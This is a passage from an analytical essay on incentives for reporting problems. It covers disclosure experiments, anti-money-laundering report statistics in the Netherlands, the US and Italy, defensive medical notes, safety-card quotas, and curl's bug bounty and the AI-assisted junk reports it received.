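An admission can also change what the speaker does next. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with advisers who earned more when the people they advised got the answer wrong. Many professions require advisers to disclose such conflicts of interest, in the hope that clients will treat the advice more cautiously.

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University, and each acted as an adviser or an estimator. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Estimators earned up to $5 for accuracy.

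In one condition, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. The estimator learned of this conflict in only one of these two conditions, from a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion. Advisers also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so Cain and colleagues could measure how much each suggestion differed from what the adviser really thought.

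| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. The estimators' errors also grew, and their earnings fell, though the fall narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .052). Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more after a disclosure, but this difference was not significant.

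The coin jars were a flawed test because most people underestimated their value, including advisers with no reason to mislead. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. With disclosure, the average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16, but individual guesses were so scattered that they were still less accurate than in the other conditions.

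Cain describes a second experiment that avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people could estimate more accurately. It had 261 participants, and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers who disclosed a conflict had to do so by hand. Advisers with a conflict suggested prices $31,351 above their private estimates when they did not disclose it and $51,562 above them when they did. Estimators now discounted the advice by about $14,000 more after a disclosure, but the advice was about $19,000 higher. The estimators' earnings per house fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87. Their guesses were also higher on average, but not significantly so.

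These estimators knew why they should distrust the advice, but they couldn't tell how much to subtract. In a smaller experiment that Cain also reports, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low. The suggestions strongly shifted their answers in both directions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

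Disclosure can also socially pressure the person who hears it. In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The burden of disclosure*, found that people could trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. So a reader may become suspicious after an admission but not act on the suspicion.

### Replications and rival explanations

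In 2019, Sunita Sah published a direct replication of the house-price experiment from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict. The evidence that disclosure harms clients was weaker. Sah found little or no support for the claim that it led them to make higher or less accurate estimates, although clients did earn less with disclosure when she combined her data with the original results.

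In a similar experiment on financial advice, however, disclosing a conflict of interest did not lead advisers to exaggerate more. It reduced their earnings and did not hurt their clients. The samples were small (34 adviser-client pairs without disclosure and 31 with it), but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosure always leads to more exaggeration.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra bias. One is *strategic exaggeration*, in which advisers expect clients to discount the advice and inflate it to compensate. The other is *moral licensing*, in which advisers feel freer to mislead people who have had a fair warning. The difference matters for token confessions. A bookkeeper whose small admission makes the auditor more trusting has no discount to compensate for, so strategic exaggeration would not lead him to behave worse. Moral licensing might lead him to do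 so if he feels that his honesty about the receipts has earned him leeway.

The evidence for moral licensing in general, where a good deed makes people behave worse afterwards, is poor. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) repeated about 20 experiments, chosen at random from those that could run online, with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. The original studies reported licensing in 73% of the findings. The repeats showed it in 8%, the opposite pattern in 20% and no effect in 72%. Moore, who had proposed licensing as an explanation for the disclosure results, helped lead the project.

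Only two of the 25 repeated findings supported licensing, and one of those was marginally significant. Both involved dishonest or immoral behavior, which is closer to the bookkeeper's case than most of the others, but two results are too few to support a conclusion. Donnelly and colleagues studied good deeds in general rather than disclosures of a conflict of interest, so Cain and colleagues' advisers may still have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate. Strategic exaggeration seems the safer explanation, and it gives little reason to expect that small confessions will make people behave worse.

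### Feedback and reputation

People who report for a living, and those who read their reports, have time to learn what works. Participants in the coin and house experiments got a little of this experience, because in the last three of the six coin rounds and the last two of the four house rounds they learned the true value from previous rounds. This did not reduce the harm from disclosure. In these rounds of the coin experiment, estimators earned slightly less and advisers slightly more, though neither difference was significant. Cain warns against concluding much from so few rounds, and thinks estimators might eventually have learned how far the advice was misleading them.

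*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews several studies in which disclosure worked better when bad advice was easier to detect. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and clients received feedback. Church and Kuang found the same when clients could punish bad advice.

Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically obvious. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range containing the true value, so a client could later see that advice outside it was a lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a client only had to choose sanctions for the system to punish every adviser who had given bad advice. Real advisers can usually claim that they believed what they said, and often they did. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but Church and Kuang also acknowledge the limitation.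 For an organisation that rewards admissions, the disagreement suggests that disclosure works better when somebody can later establish what the speaker knew.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse. They also suggest that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money that suggest disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid conflicts of interest. Having to disclose a conflict could discourage advisers from accepting it, so the benefit came from those who had no conflict to disclose.

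Cain and colleagues assigned disclosure at random, so they can attribute the difference in advice to the disclosure itself. Nobody can do the same by comparing areas with many and few false tornado warnings, because those warnings weren't assigned at random. But Cain's advisers had to disclose, earned nothing for it, and didn't choose which of several faults to mention. A tester who has filed hundreds of paid bug reports has had time to learn which ones earn money and which ones get checked. Experiments with only four houses or six jars of coins are too short to show how she would use that knowledge.

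## Records from organisations where reporting is required

Banks have reported suspicious customers for decades, long enough to learn which mistakes get them into trouble. Doctors who fear lawsuits and workers who must hand in safety cards are under similar pressure, but there is less data on them.

### Three million reports a year

The Netherlands publishes unusually detailed figures. Dutch banks, payment companies, casinos and many other businesses must report unusual transactions to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), a government office that analyses the reports and passes the suspicious ones to investigators. The figures below up to 2024 come from *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend*, the full Dutch report of a 2026 audit by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). Those for 2025 come from FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026).

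| Year | Reports received | Declared suspicious that year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 722,247 | 103,947 | 14% |
| 2021 | 1,230,411 | 96,676 | 8% |
| 2022 | 1,896,176 | 91,893 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,334,167 | 180,578 | 8% |
| 2024 | 3,484,373 | 118,408 | 3% |
| 2025 | over 3 million | 92,043 | about 3% |

Between 2020 and 2024 the number of reports rose almost fivefold, but the number declared suspicious rose by only 14%.

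American banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives them. Nobody publishes a reliable figure for how many are useful. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, the banks that kept track said law enforcement had followed up a median of 4% of their reports. The institute represents large banks, which want lighter rules, and the 4% figure excludes cases where an investigator found a report in FinCEN's database and never contacted the bank.

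### Why a falling share is weak evidence

The fall in the share of reports that the Dutch FIU declared suspicious fits the dilution of information that Takáts predicted, but the share would also have fallen if the extra reports had been just as good as the old ones. The FIU can't read them all, and an office that can work through about 100,000 reports a year will declare a smaller share suspicious whenever more arrive. The FIU's staff grew from 83 in 2021 to 109 in 2024, while the number of reports nearly tripled.

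It is also unclear how many reports the FIU has examined, because the Algemene Rekenkamer found that it keeps no record of which ones its analysts have looked at. Nor does it rank incoming reports by risk. Analysts search the database for topics that interest investigators, then use their own expertise to choose from the results. Two analysts might choose differently, and a report that never comes up in a search may stay unread until the FIU deletes it after five years.

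Just over half of the transactions declared suspicious in 2025 came from a different process, in which the FIU matches reports against lists of people already under investigation. Matching finds the report on a known suspect however many other reports are in the database, so over-reporting does it little harm. Over-reporting should do more harm to the FIU's own investigations, which can identify launderers the police don't yet know about. The number of suspicious transactions from these investigations fell from 61,410 in 2024 to 37,545 in 2025. This drop is consistent with dilution, but FIU-the Netherlands says the number always fluctuates, and it also lost experienced investigators in 2025 and spent time testing new software.

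The count of reports is unreliable too. If a fraudster takes €1,000 from a victim 100 times, one bank may file a single report for €100,000 and another may file 100 reports. Leasing companies' reports rose from 87 to 389 in 2025 because one company reported a fraud with over 350 transactions. Credit card reports rose from 10,771 in 2023 to more than 420,000 in 2024, after the Dutch central bank (DNB), which supervises the card companies, told them to report all forms of fraud, including old cases. The number of credit card reports fell to about 191,000 in 2025. About half of the transactions reported in 2025 had no direct link to the Netherlands beyond passing through a Dutch company.

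Banks accounted for less than half of the growth in reports. Their reports rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit (2026), but their share of the total fell from about a third to 15%.

### What a bank's suspicion adds

The Dutch figures are more useful for comparing two kinds of report. Businesses must report transactions that meet a fixed criterion, such as credit card payments above €15,000. They must also report transactions when they suspect a crime, and explain why. In 2025, 60% of reports were based on a fixed criterion and 40% on suspicion. But reports based on suspicion accounted for about 87% of the transactions that the FIU declared suspicious, so a transaction reported on suspicion was about ten times as likely to be declared suspicious as one reported under a fixed criterion.

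Even if analysts prefer reports that come with an explanation, that can't fully account for the difference, because suspicion-based reports also made up 88% of the transactions that the FIU found by matching names. Some businesses may have become suspicious only after they heard about an investigation, which would exaggerate their skill. Even so, the difference is large enough to support Takáts's assumption that a bank's judgement gives the authorities information that its raw data doesn't.

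Rules that leave no room for judgement can produce many useless reports. The Netherlands once required businesses to report any transaction that involved a country on an EU blacklist. Couvée reports in *Dutch FIU Overwhelmed by Blanket Reporting of Funds Tied to High-Risk Nations* that this led to roughly 358,000 reports in a single year, fewer than 1% of which contained potential evidence of a crime. A bank that followed the rule had no choice about which transactions to include, so fear of fines can't explain how poor these reports were.

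### The Dutch exception and how it ended

Takáts backed his theory with American evidence that banks were filing more reports while prosecutions for money laundering stayed low or fell. Banks and other deposit-takers filed 163,000 reports in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007. But the number of prosecutions also depends on what prosecutors choose to work on, and the September 11 attacks changed their priorities during this period.

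Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, compared these figures with Dutch ones. Both countries had begun to rely more on banks' judgement and less on fixed criteria, the United States in 1996 and the Netherlands in 2005. In the Netherlands, reports fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. As measures of quality, Unger and van Waarden used the share of banks' reports that the FIU declared suspicious, which was 48% in 2007, and convictions for money laundering, which rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

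They attributed the difference to the two countries' legal systems. American authorities had fined Riggs Bank $25 million and ABN AMRO $80 million for failing to report. The maximum Dutch fine was €150,000, and a business that didn't report was very unlikely to get one. The Dutch government had also worked out the new criteria with the banks and other industries.

The case is weaker than it looks. The fall in reports excludes money transfer companies, which filed 88% of all Dutch reports in 2007. Excluding them was reasonable because Western Union and MoneyGram had only recently become subject to the rules, but the total rose when they were included. In 2005 the government also raised the amount above which banks had to report certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced the number of reports even if the banks' judgement had stayed the same. The 48% figure covers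 only one year, so it can't show an improvement. Convictions did rise, but money laundering had been a separate crime in the Netherlands only since 2001, and prosecutors would probably have brought more cases anyway as they gained experience with the new law.

The Netherlands later became much stricter. Several banks agreed to large settlements with prosecutors in 2018 and 2021, and DNB required others to complete improvement programs that took years. Dutch banks filed 5,900 reports in 2007 and about 90 times as many in 2024. Changes in the rules and in the way banks count transactions explain some of the increase, but the Netherlands Court of Audit attributes part of the recent growth to the improvement programs. This fits Takáts's explanation better than one based on a lasting difference in national culture.

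DNB suspects that its strictness contributed to excessive checks. It told the auditors that settlements and fines had made banks avoid any risk. Vague rules added to the problem, because banks could treat DNB's examples of how to comply as requirements, and they did extra work to be safe when it gave none. DNB announced in 2022 that it would pay attention to unnecessary checks, but the auditors read 31 of its investigations and assessments from 2020 to 2024 and found only one that mentioned them.

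Complying with anti-money-laundering rules cost Dutch banks about €1.6 billion in 2024, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Anti-money laundering checks serious consequences for citizens unknown benefits* (2026). Eight banks employed about 13,000 full-time staff for this work, while the Financial Intelligence Unit had 109 people to deal with the reports.

Customers suffer as well. Mosques and migrant churches described far more intrusive checks than Catholic and Protestant churches did, and some of the groups the auditors studied had trouble opening or keeping a bank account. Of the bank reports the auditors examined, 61.8% concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames. The auditors could not explain this disproportionate share, but considered discrimination a possible cause. A bank concerned only with avoiding fines has no reason to consider these harms.

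### Two studies of Italian banks

The best evidence that pressure can produce useful reports comes from Gara and colleagues' study of bank inspections in Italy. They had quarterly data from 2012 and 2013 on 736 banks, 325 of which were inspected. They compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at similar uninspected banks, and found that inspections led banks to file about 18% more reports.

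They measured quality by the rating from 0 to 5 that the Italian FIU gives each report, based on an algorithm and its analysts' assessment. After an inspection, a bank filed about 1.6 more low-rated reports per quarter and 1.7 more high-rated ones. Roughly half of the extra reports were therefore rated high, the same proportion as among the banks' reports in general. If the banks had only lowered their thresholds for reporting, the extra reports should have been rated lower than the rest. The inspected banks had apparently been overlooking good cases.

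The increase came mainly from inspections that ended in a reprimand or stronger action. Inspections without consequences had no clear effect. The banks that received reprimands had often been reporting too little, which limits what the study can show about over-reporting. The authorities also didn't choose which banks to inspect at random, so the comparison is reliable only if the researchers adjusted for the important differences between banks.

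Banks also grade the risk of each report themselves. The inspections led them to file 17% more reports that they graded as high-risk but only 7% more that they graded as low-risk, and the FIU's ratings didn't shift in the same way. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks either sincerely thought they had found riskier transactions or wanted to look more diligent. If they wanted to look diligent, asking reporters how confident they are may not help the authorities sort through an excess of reports, because pressure would inflate the grades as well as the number of reports.

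dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a gloomier conclusion about the years just before. They studied 103 Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012, after Italy had started to rely more on banks' judgement. In their view, banks lowered their reporting thresholds, which led to more false alarms but fewer misses.

The researchers measured false alarms by how many reports the FIU dismissed. Dismissals rose from 7.5% of the reports it analysed in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009, but fell to 4.0% by 2011. The researchers attribute the fall to a new computer system at the FIU. If so, the dismissal rate depends on how the FIU processes reports as well as on how accurate they are, which makes the earlier rise hard to interpret too. They also used the share of reports the FIU had not yet analysed, which peaked at 37% in 2011, although reports in the backlog may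 be good ones.

Their evidence on thresholds is also weak. Nobody can observe a bank's threshold, so they inferred it from the number of reports relative to crimes such as fraud and drug trafficking. The finding that a lower threshold goes with more reports is therefore nearly true by definition. They also say that money laundering fell where thresholds were higher, but the coefficients in their table have the opposite sign. They had no data on misses and relied on their model's prediction to conclude that misses had fallen.

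The study by Gara and colleagues is more convincing because it compares the same banks before and after an inspection and uses a rating of each report. Neither study tracked whether reports led to convictions, so "quality" in both means the FIU's opinion.

### What the authorities changed in 2025 and 2026

American authorities have begun to reduce the paperwork. On October 9, 2025, FinCEN (2025) published guidance that banks need not document a decision not to file a report, though it had previously encouraged them to do so. If a bank still wants a record, a short statement is usually enough.

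The guidance also covers customers who split cash deposits to avoid the automatic reports on transactions above $10,000. According to Mondaq's *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements*, a bank need not file a suspicious activity report just because a deposit is at or below that amount, unless it has reason to believe the customer is trying to avoid the automatic report. John Hurley, a senior Treasury official, said in FinCEN's announcement that the department wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity". According to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, he had earlier acknowledged banks' complaint that they had to keep more and more documentation of their filing decisions.

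The earlier formula for the reporting threshold shows why documentation matters. If filing a report costs f and documenting a decision not to file costs D, a bank reports when

p > (C + f − D) / (R + L + C)

The cost of documenting a decision not to file offsets some or all of the cost of filing. With C = 0, R = 1, L = 8 and f = 1, the threshold is 11% if the bank doesn't have to document that decision (D = 0). The threshold drops to 5.6% when D = 0.5, and when D = 1 the bank does best to report everything. Removing the documentation requirement should therefore have much the same effect as the fee that Takáts proposed.

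The effect may be small in practice, because FinCEN did not reduce the fines for missing a real case, and a bank without a record will find it harder to defend its decision later. The Mondaq legal note on filing requirements still describes documenting these decisions as prudent. As long as banks follow such advice, D will stay above zero.

Dutch businesses must report unusual transactions, while most European countries require reports only of suspicious ones. EU rules that take effect in 2027 will end this difference, and a new EU authority is due to start supervising selected institutions in 2028. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *National supervision of banks* notes that the authority will take over some of DNB's work. The Court of Audit also wants DNB and the FIU to pay more attention to the quality of banks' reports, which neither assesses in practice.

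One European rule has already reduced the number of Dutch reports. Since the end of 2024, crypto companies no longer have to report every transaction of €15,000 or more, and many foreign ones no longer have to report to the Netherlands at all. Crypto companies' reports fell by 44% in 2025, though FIU-the Netherlands says it has not lost useful information, because other European countries still share relevant transactions. Part of the fall happened because companies now report to a different country, so another fall in Dutch reports when the 2027 rules come in would be poor evidence that banks had become more selective.

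### Medical notes written with lawsuits in mind

Doctors write notes mainly to record care, but they may also write them for a lawyer who could read them years later. They might list every unlikely diagnosis they considered, or record that they warned the patient about a remote risk. Such defensive documentation resembles a bank's file on why it didn't report a customer. It becomes harmful when the next doctor can't find important information in the notes.

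In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade at an Academic Medical Center* (2021), Rule, Bedrick and colleagues analysed 2.7 million notes from one American institution. The median length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, and the share of text repeated from the patient's earlier notes rose from 48% to 59%. In *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017), Wang, Khanna and Najafi found that clinicians had typed only 18% of the text in hospital notes. They had copied 46%, and the software had imported the other 36% from elsewhere in the record.

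Doctors say they write more because they fear complaints. In a survey of British general practitioners that Nicholas Summerton published in 1995, nearly all of the 300 who replied said the possibility of a complaint had changed how they practised, and more detailed notes were a common change. But the survey relied on doctors' own accounts of their motives, and a more detailed note can also help the patient.

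Longer notes have at least two other explanations. Software makes copying easy, so a doctor may paste in yesterday's note to save time, with no thought of lawsuits. American billing rules also long tied the payment for a visit partly to how much of the patient's history and examination the doctor documented. Downing, Bates and Longhurst reported in 2018 that American notes were nearly four times as long as notes in other countries that used the same software. This suggests that software alone isn't responsible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of billing from that of the fear of lawsuits, because the United States differs from other countries in both.

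A change in the billing rules in 2021 partly tested whether billing requirements were keeping notes long. Doctors no longer had to document a detailed history and examination to justify a higher payment for an office visit. *Early Changes in Billing and Notes After Evaluation and Management Guideline Change* (Apathy, Hare and colleagues, 2022) found no meaningful reduction in the length of notes soon afterwards. Either billing mattered less than many doctors thought, or doctors kept using templates built for the old rules. Fear of lawsuits may also have kept notes long, but malpractice laws didn't change at the same time, so the study can't show whether it did.

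### Safety cards by quota

Many construction and energy companies ask workers to fill in a card when they see a hazard, an unsafe act or a near miss (an event that could have caused an injury but didn't). Some set a quota, such as one card per worker per week, and managers may have to meet a target for the whole site.

A quota requires a worker to hand in a card even when he sees no hazards, whereas a bank with no suspicious customers has no missed laundering to be fined for. If 200 workers must each file one card a week and the site has 30 hazards worth reporting, at least 170 cards will be trivial, duplicated or invented. The quota also gives a worker who finds two serious hazards no reason to file a second card, and he might sensibly save one hazard for next week.

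The evidence on such cards comes mostly from individual workplaces. In the weeks before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, consultants surveyed its workers for Transocean, the rig's owner. According to The New York Times, many workers had entered fake data in the company's system for recording safety observations, and the consultants concluded that this had distorted the company's view of safety on the rig. The fake entries did not cause the blowout, but nearly everyone the consultants interviewed thought the system was counterproductive.

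Oswald, Sherratt and Smith (2018), in *Problems with Safety Observation Reporting*, studied a British construction project worth more than £500 million. They described a system that emphasised the number of reports, while workers were reluctant to file ones that could get their colleagues into trouble. Workers on a site like this can meet a reporting target by filing too many cards about minor problems, such as untidy cables, and still not report a supervisor who skips inspections.

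The effect of dropping a quota is harder to judge. The number of cards will probably fall, but that could be because workers have stopped inventing hazards or because they have stopped reporting real ones. Managers could learn more by checking a random sample of cards from before and after the change. They could also look at how many cards each worker filed under the quota. If nearly everyone handed in exactly the required number, many of them on the last day of the month, the quota probably determined the count more than the hazards did.

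### Estimating what nobody reported

None of these records can show recall, the share of real problems that get reported. Convictions can't show it either, because the police find only some of the laundering that banks miss. There is also no equivalent of patients' charts to check the banks' reports against.

A partial solution is to check a sample of the cases that someone considered and decided not to report. Suppose a bank's software flags 10,000 transactions, and staff report 1,000 and dismiss 9,000. Investigators confirm that 400 of the reports were true. An examiner investigates 300 of the dismissed transactions, chosen at random, and finds that six were laundering. This 2% rate suggests that the bank dismissed about 180 laundering transactions in total, so its recall was about 69% (400 out of 580). Because the estimate is based on only six cases, the true recall could plausibly be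 from about 50% to 85%.

This method misses any laundering that the software never flagged. To estimate that, the examiner would also have to sample the bank's ordinary transactions, where laundering is so rare that a sample of 300 would probably contain none.

The examiner also needs to know which transactions the bank considered and dismissed, and preferably why. FinCEN's new guidance may therefore make missed cases harder to study, even if it reduces needless reports. A bank could list every dismissed transaction and write a full explanation only for a random sample. That would avoid most of the paperwork and still let an examiner estimate how much the bank misses.

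## Records from organisations where reporting is paid or earns leniency

If a report takes almost no effort to file, it can be worth sending one that is almost certainly wrong, even when only true reports are paid for. The software project curl has published detailed figures on this, both from years when it paid for reports and from 2026, when it stopped paying.

### A bug bounty that worked for five years

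curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer estimates that phones, cars, televisions and other products contain up to 30 billion copies of it. In April 2019 the project set up a *bug bounty*, which paid anyone who reported a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Reports went through HackerOne, a platform for such programs.

In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Daniel Stenberg reviewed the first five and a half years of curl's bug bounty. He founded curl and is one of the seven people who assess the reports. The team had received 477 reports, about seven a month, and confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities. Another 92 described ordinary bugs that didn't affect security, and 311 described neither. The precision of the reports was therefore about 15% if only vulnerabilities count as hits and 35% if any real bug does.

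The project paid about $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one. It made 69 payments to 27 people, and 44 of those payments went to just five people. Most of the benefit therefore came from a few people who knew the code well.

Stenberg considered the bounty a great success even though about two thirds of the reports were worthless. The worst ones took only a few minutes to dismiss, but long, plausible reports that turned out to be wrong took much longer. A hundred obviously bad reports at three minutes each take five hours, while ten convincing ones at four hours each take 40 hours. Precision alone therefore doesn't measure how much work false alarms create.

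HackerOne also lowered a reporter's reputation score if the team closed their report as "not applicable". Some reporters then argued for "informative" instead, which carried no penalty. Stenberg thought the score was a mild deterrent, but enforcing it created more work.

### Reports become cheap

Finding a flaw in curl used to take a lot of effort. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Stenberg complained that by 2025 people could ask a language model to find one and make it sound horrible, then send off the result. One report from May 2025 explained an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages, and included a log from a debugging tool. The function it described did not exist in curl, and the log was fake. Stenberg said he spent far too much time on the report.

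The same bounty could start to attract junk if reports become cheaper to file, as the formula for the reporting threshold shows. If there is no penalty for a false report or for staying silent, a reporter gains on average when the probability of a reward is above f/R, the cost of filing divided by the reward. With the average reward of $1,220, the threshold is about 25% for a report that takes $300 worth of work, and 0.4% if an AI tool cuts that cost to $5.

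Stenberg thinks many people who sent junk sincerely believe that a chatbot will find a flaw if they ask it to. Others seemed more strategic. He said every report was labelled critical because a critical flaw could earn up to $10,000, though none of the first 73 confirmed flaws had been.

Judging by the comparisons in Stenberg's *The pressure*, curl received two to two and a half times as many reports in 2025 as in 2024. Fewer than 5% of the 2025 reports identified a vulnerability. That means at most 12 or 13 real vulnerabilities were reported in 2025 for every 15 in 2024. An increase in junk reports alone would not explain this drop. Stenberg suggests that reporters may have found the easy vulnerabilities in the first five years.

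Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of December 20, 2025 describes a week in which the team received twelve reports on HackerOne, none of them a confirmed vulnerability. The team also received a stream of good reports that week, some of them by email. The confirmation rate on HackerOne therefore somewhat understates the quality of the information the project received.

### Asking reporters whether they used AI

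Stenberg tried to filter the reports by asking on the submission form whether the reporter had used AI. According to Brockmeier, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it.

The earlier condition for admitting a fault, s + dF > K, explains why. An admission earned no reward (s = 0) and marked the report as probable junk, so K was substantial. Stenberg could only guess who was lying, based on signs such as excessive politeness and perfect English. He tried banning people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day, so even a reporter he caught lost little. Public shaming worked slightly better but did not stop the reports.

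The answers would soon have stopped being useful anyway, because by April 2026 almost every report involved AI, including the good ones. Stenberg no longer cared which tool people used. curl's current disclosure policy asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own voice, which the team can judge by reading the report.

### After the payments stopped

In January 2026 the team received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. The project ended the bounty on January 31 and moved reporting to GitHub, which hosts curl's code. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) quotes a notice in which the developers explained that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

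On February 4, 2026, Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference. In his February 12 newsletter, *Daniel's week*, he noted fewer reports but said it was too early to know why. AI-written junk had already reached the new inbox, along with a real flaw that had been in the code for over twenty years. By the end of the month, the junk reports had largely stopped.

The team then returned to HackerOne on March 1 because GitHub lacked features such as a way to publish rejected reports, but it still didn't pay for reports. From then on, reports were more frequent than ever and much better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16% and said that junk was no longer a problem.

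| Period | Payment | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | About 7 a month | About 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | 2 to 2.5 times the 2024 rate | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Fewer than before | At least one report |
| March to May 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% (April) |

Reports improved greatly between the periods in the first and last rows, even though the percentages are similar. In the early years, 19% of reports described ordinary bugs. Stenberg later put that share at about 43% for reports from earlier in 2026. This means close to 60% of the 2026 reports described a real problem of some kind, compared with 35% in the early years.

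Classing a problem as a bug or a vulnerability also takes judgement. In *Daniel's week* of April 18, 2026, Stenberg writes that the team had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then decided it was "just a bug". A few such decisions can noticeably change a confirmation rate of around 15%.

### Too many good reports

Better reports did not reduce the team's work. By mid-April a new one arrived every 20 hours on average, and by late May there was more than one a day. Even a true report about a minor flaw requires someone to verify it, fix the flaw, find out when it entered the code and publish an advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on this work, and his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

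The number of real flaws kept exceeding his forecasts. In April he expected the project to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. In *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026, he raised that to more than 70. By autumn the team had confirmed 81.

In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole month. Stenberg, in a blog page that opens with *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The developers went back to reviewing features and correcting documentation, work that the reports had displaced. He knew of no harm to users but said it was too early to be sure. An attacker who found a flaw in July would have had no reason to tell anyone, so the absence of known harm doesn't establish that the reports were safe to ignore.

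Unread reports could easily have included an important one. The release planned for October 14 included fixes for 22 vulnerabilities. The team rated one of them "high", the second-worst of its four levels, and brought the release forward by a few weeks because of it. The project had published only two others that serious since 2021.

Since October 26, reporters have had to post curl flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, while serious ones stay private on HackerOne. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of recent reports had quickly turned out to be below "high" severity. Public reports let outsiders help assess the flaws and write the advisories. Attackers can also learn about a flaw before it is fixed, which the team evidently considers an acceptable risk for minor problems.

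As before, reports compete for a reader's time, but here most of them are true, so a higher reporting threshold wouldn't solve the problem. The team has to sort the reports by how much harm each flaw could do, as well as by how likely it is to be real.

### Was the bounty to blame?

The curl developers blamed the bounty for the junk reports, and the fall in reports after they ended it seems to support them. But Stenberg reports, from figures HackerOne gave the team, that volume at comparable paying projects, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed mostly flat or fell slightly over the bounty's last four quarters. People could send those projects AI-written reports just as easily, so something else about curl, perhaps its fame, must have mattered too. Stenberg doesn't claim to know what it was.

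A project can also receive a surge of reports without paying for them. At Stenberg's talk, an audience member said their project had never had a bounty but had seen a 600% increase in such reports. This is weaker evidence because nobody gave the underlying numbers, and an increase from two reports to fourteen would also be 600%.

The timing doesn't show whether money had attracted the junk, because the platform changed on the same day as the payments. People used to HackerOne may not have found the new address at first. The return to HackerOne in March was a better test. The junk did not come back, which is what one would expect if money had attracted it.

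But AI tools had also improved by then. When someone on social media asked what curl had changed to get better reports, Stenberg answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026, he wrote that developers from more than twenty other projects had told him in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend. The poll probably reached people who already shared his concerns, but its results fit his explanation. The end of curl's bounty can't explain better reports at Firefox or the Linux kernel.

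Better tools therefore seem to be the main reason for the rise in quality. Ending the bounty may have kept away some people hoping for a lucky payout, but curl's figures can't show how many. Comparing curl with similar projects that kept paying throughout 2026 would help, though there may be fewer of these because the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards for years, paused payouts that spring.

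The project didn't need to pay to receive many true reports. Reporters can have other rewards, so R does not fall to zero when the payments stop. A confirmed vulnerability gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE, which looks good on a security researcher's résumé. In February, after the payments had ended, one reporter was appealing to Mitre, an organisation that helps run the catalogue, because curl's team had refused to issue a number for the reporter's find.

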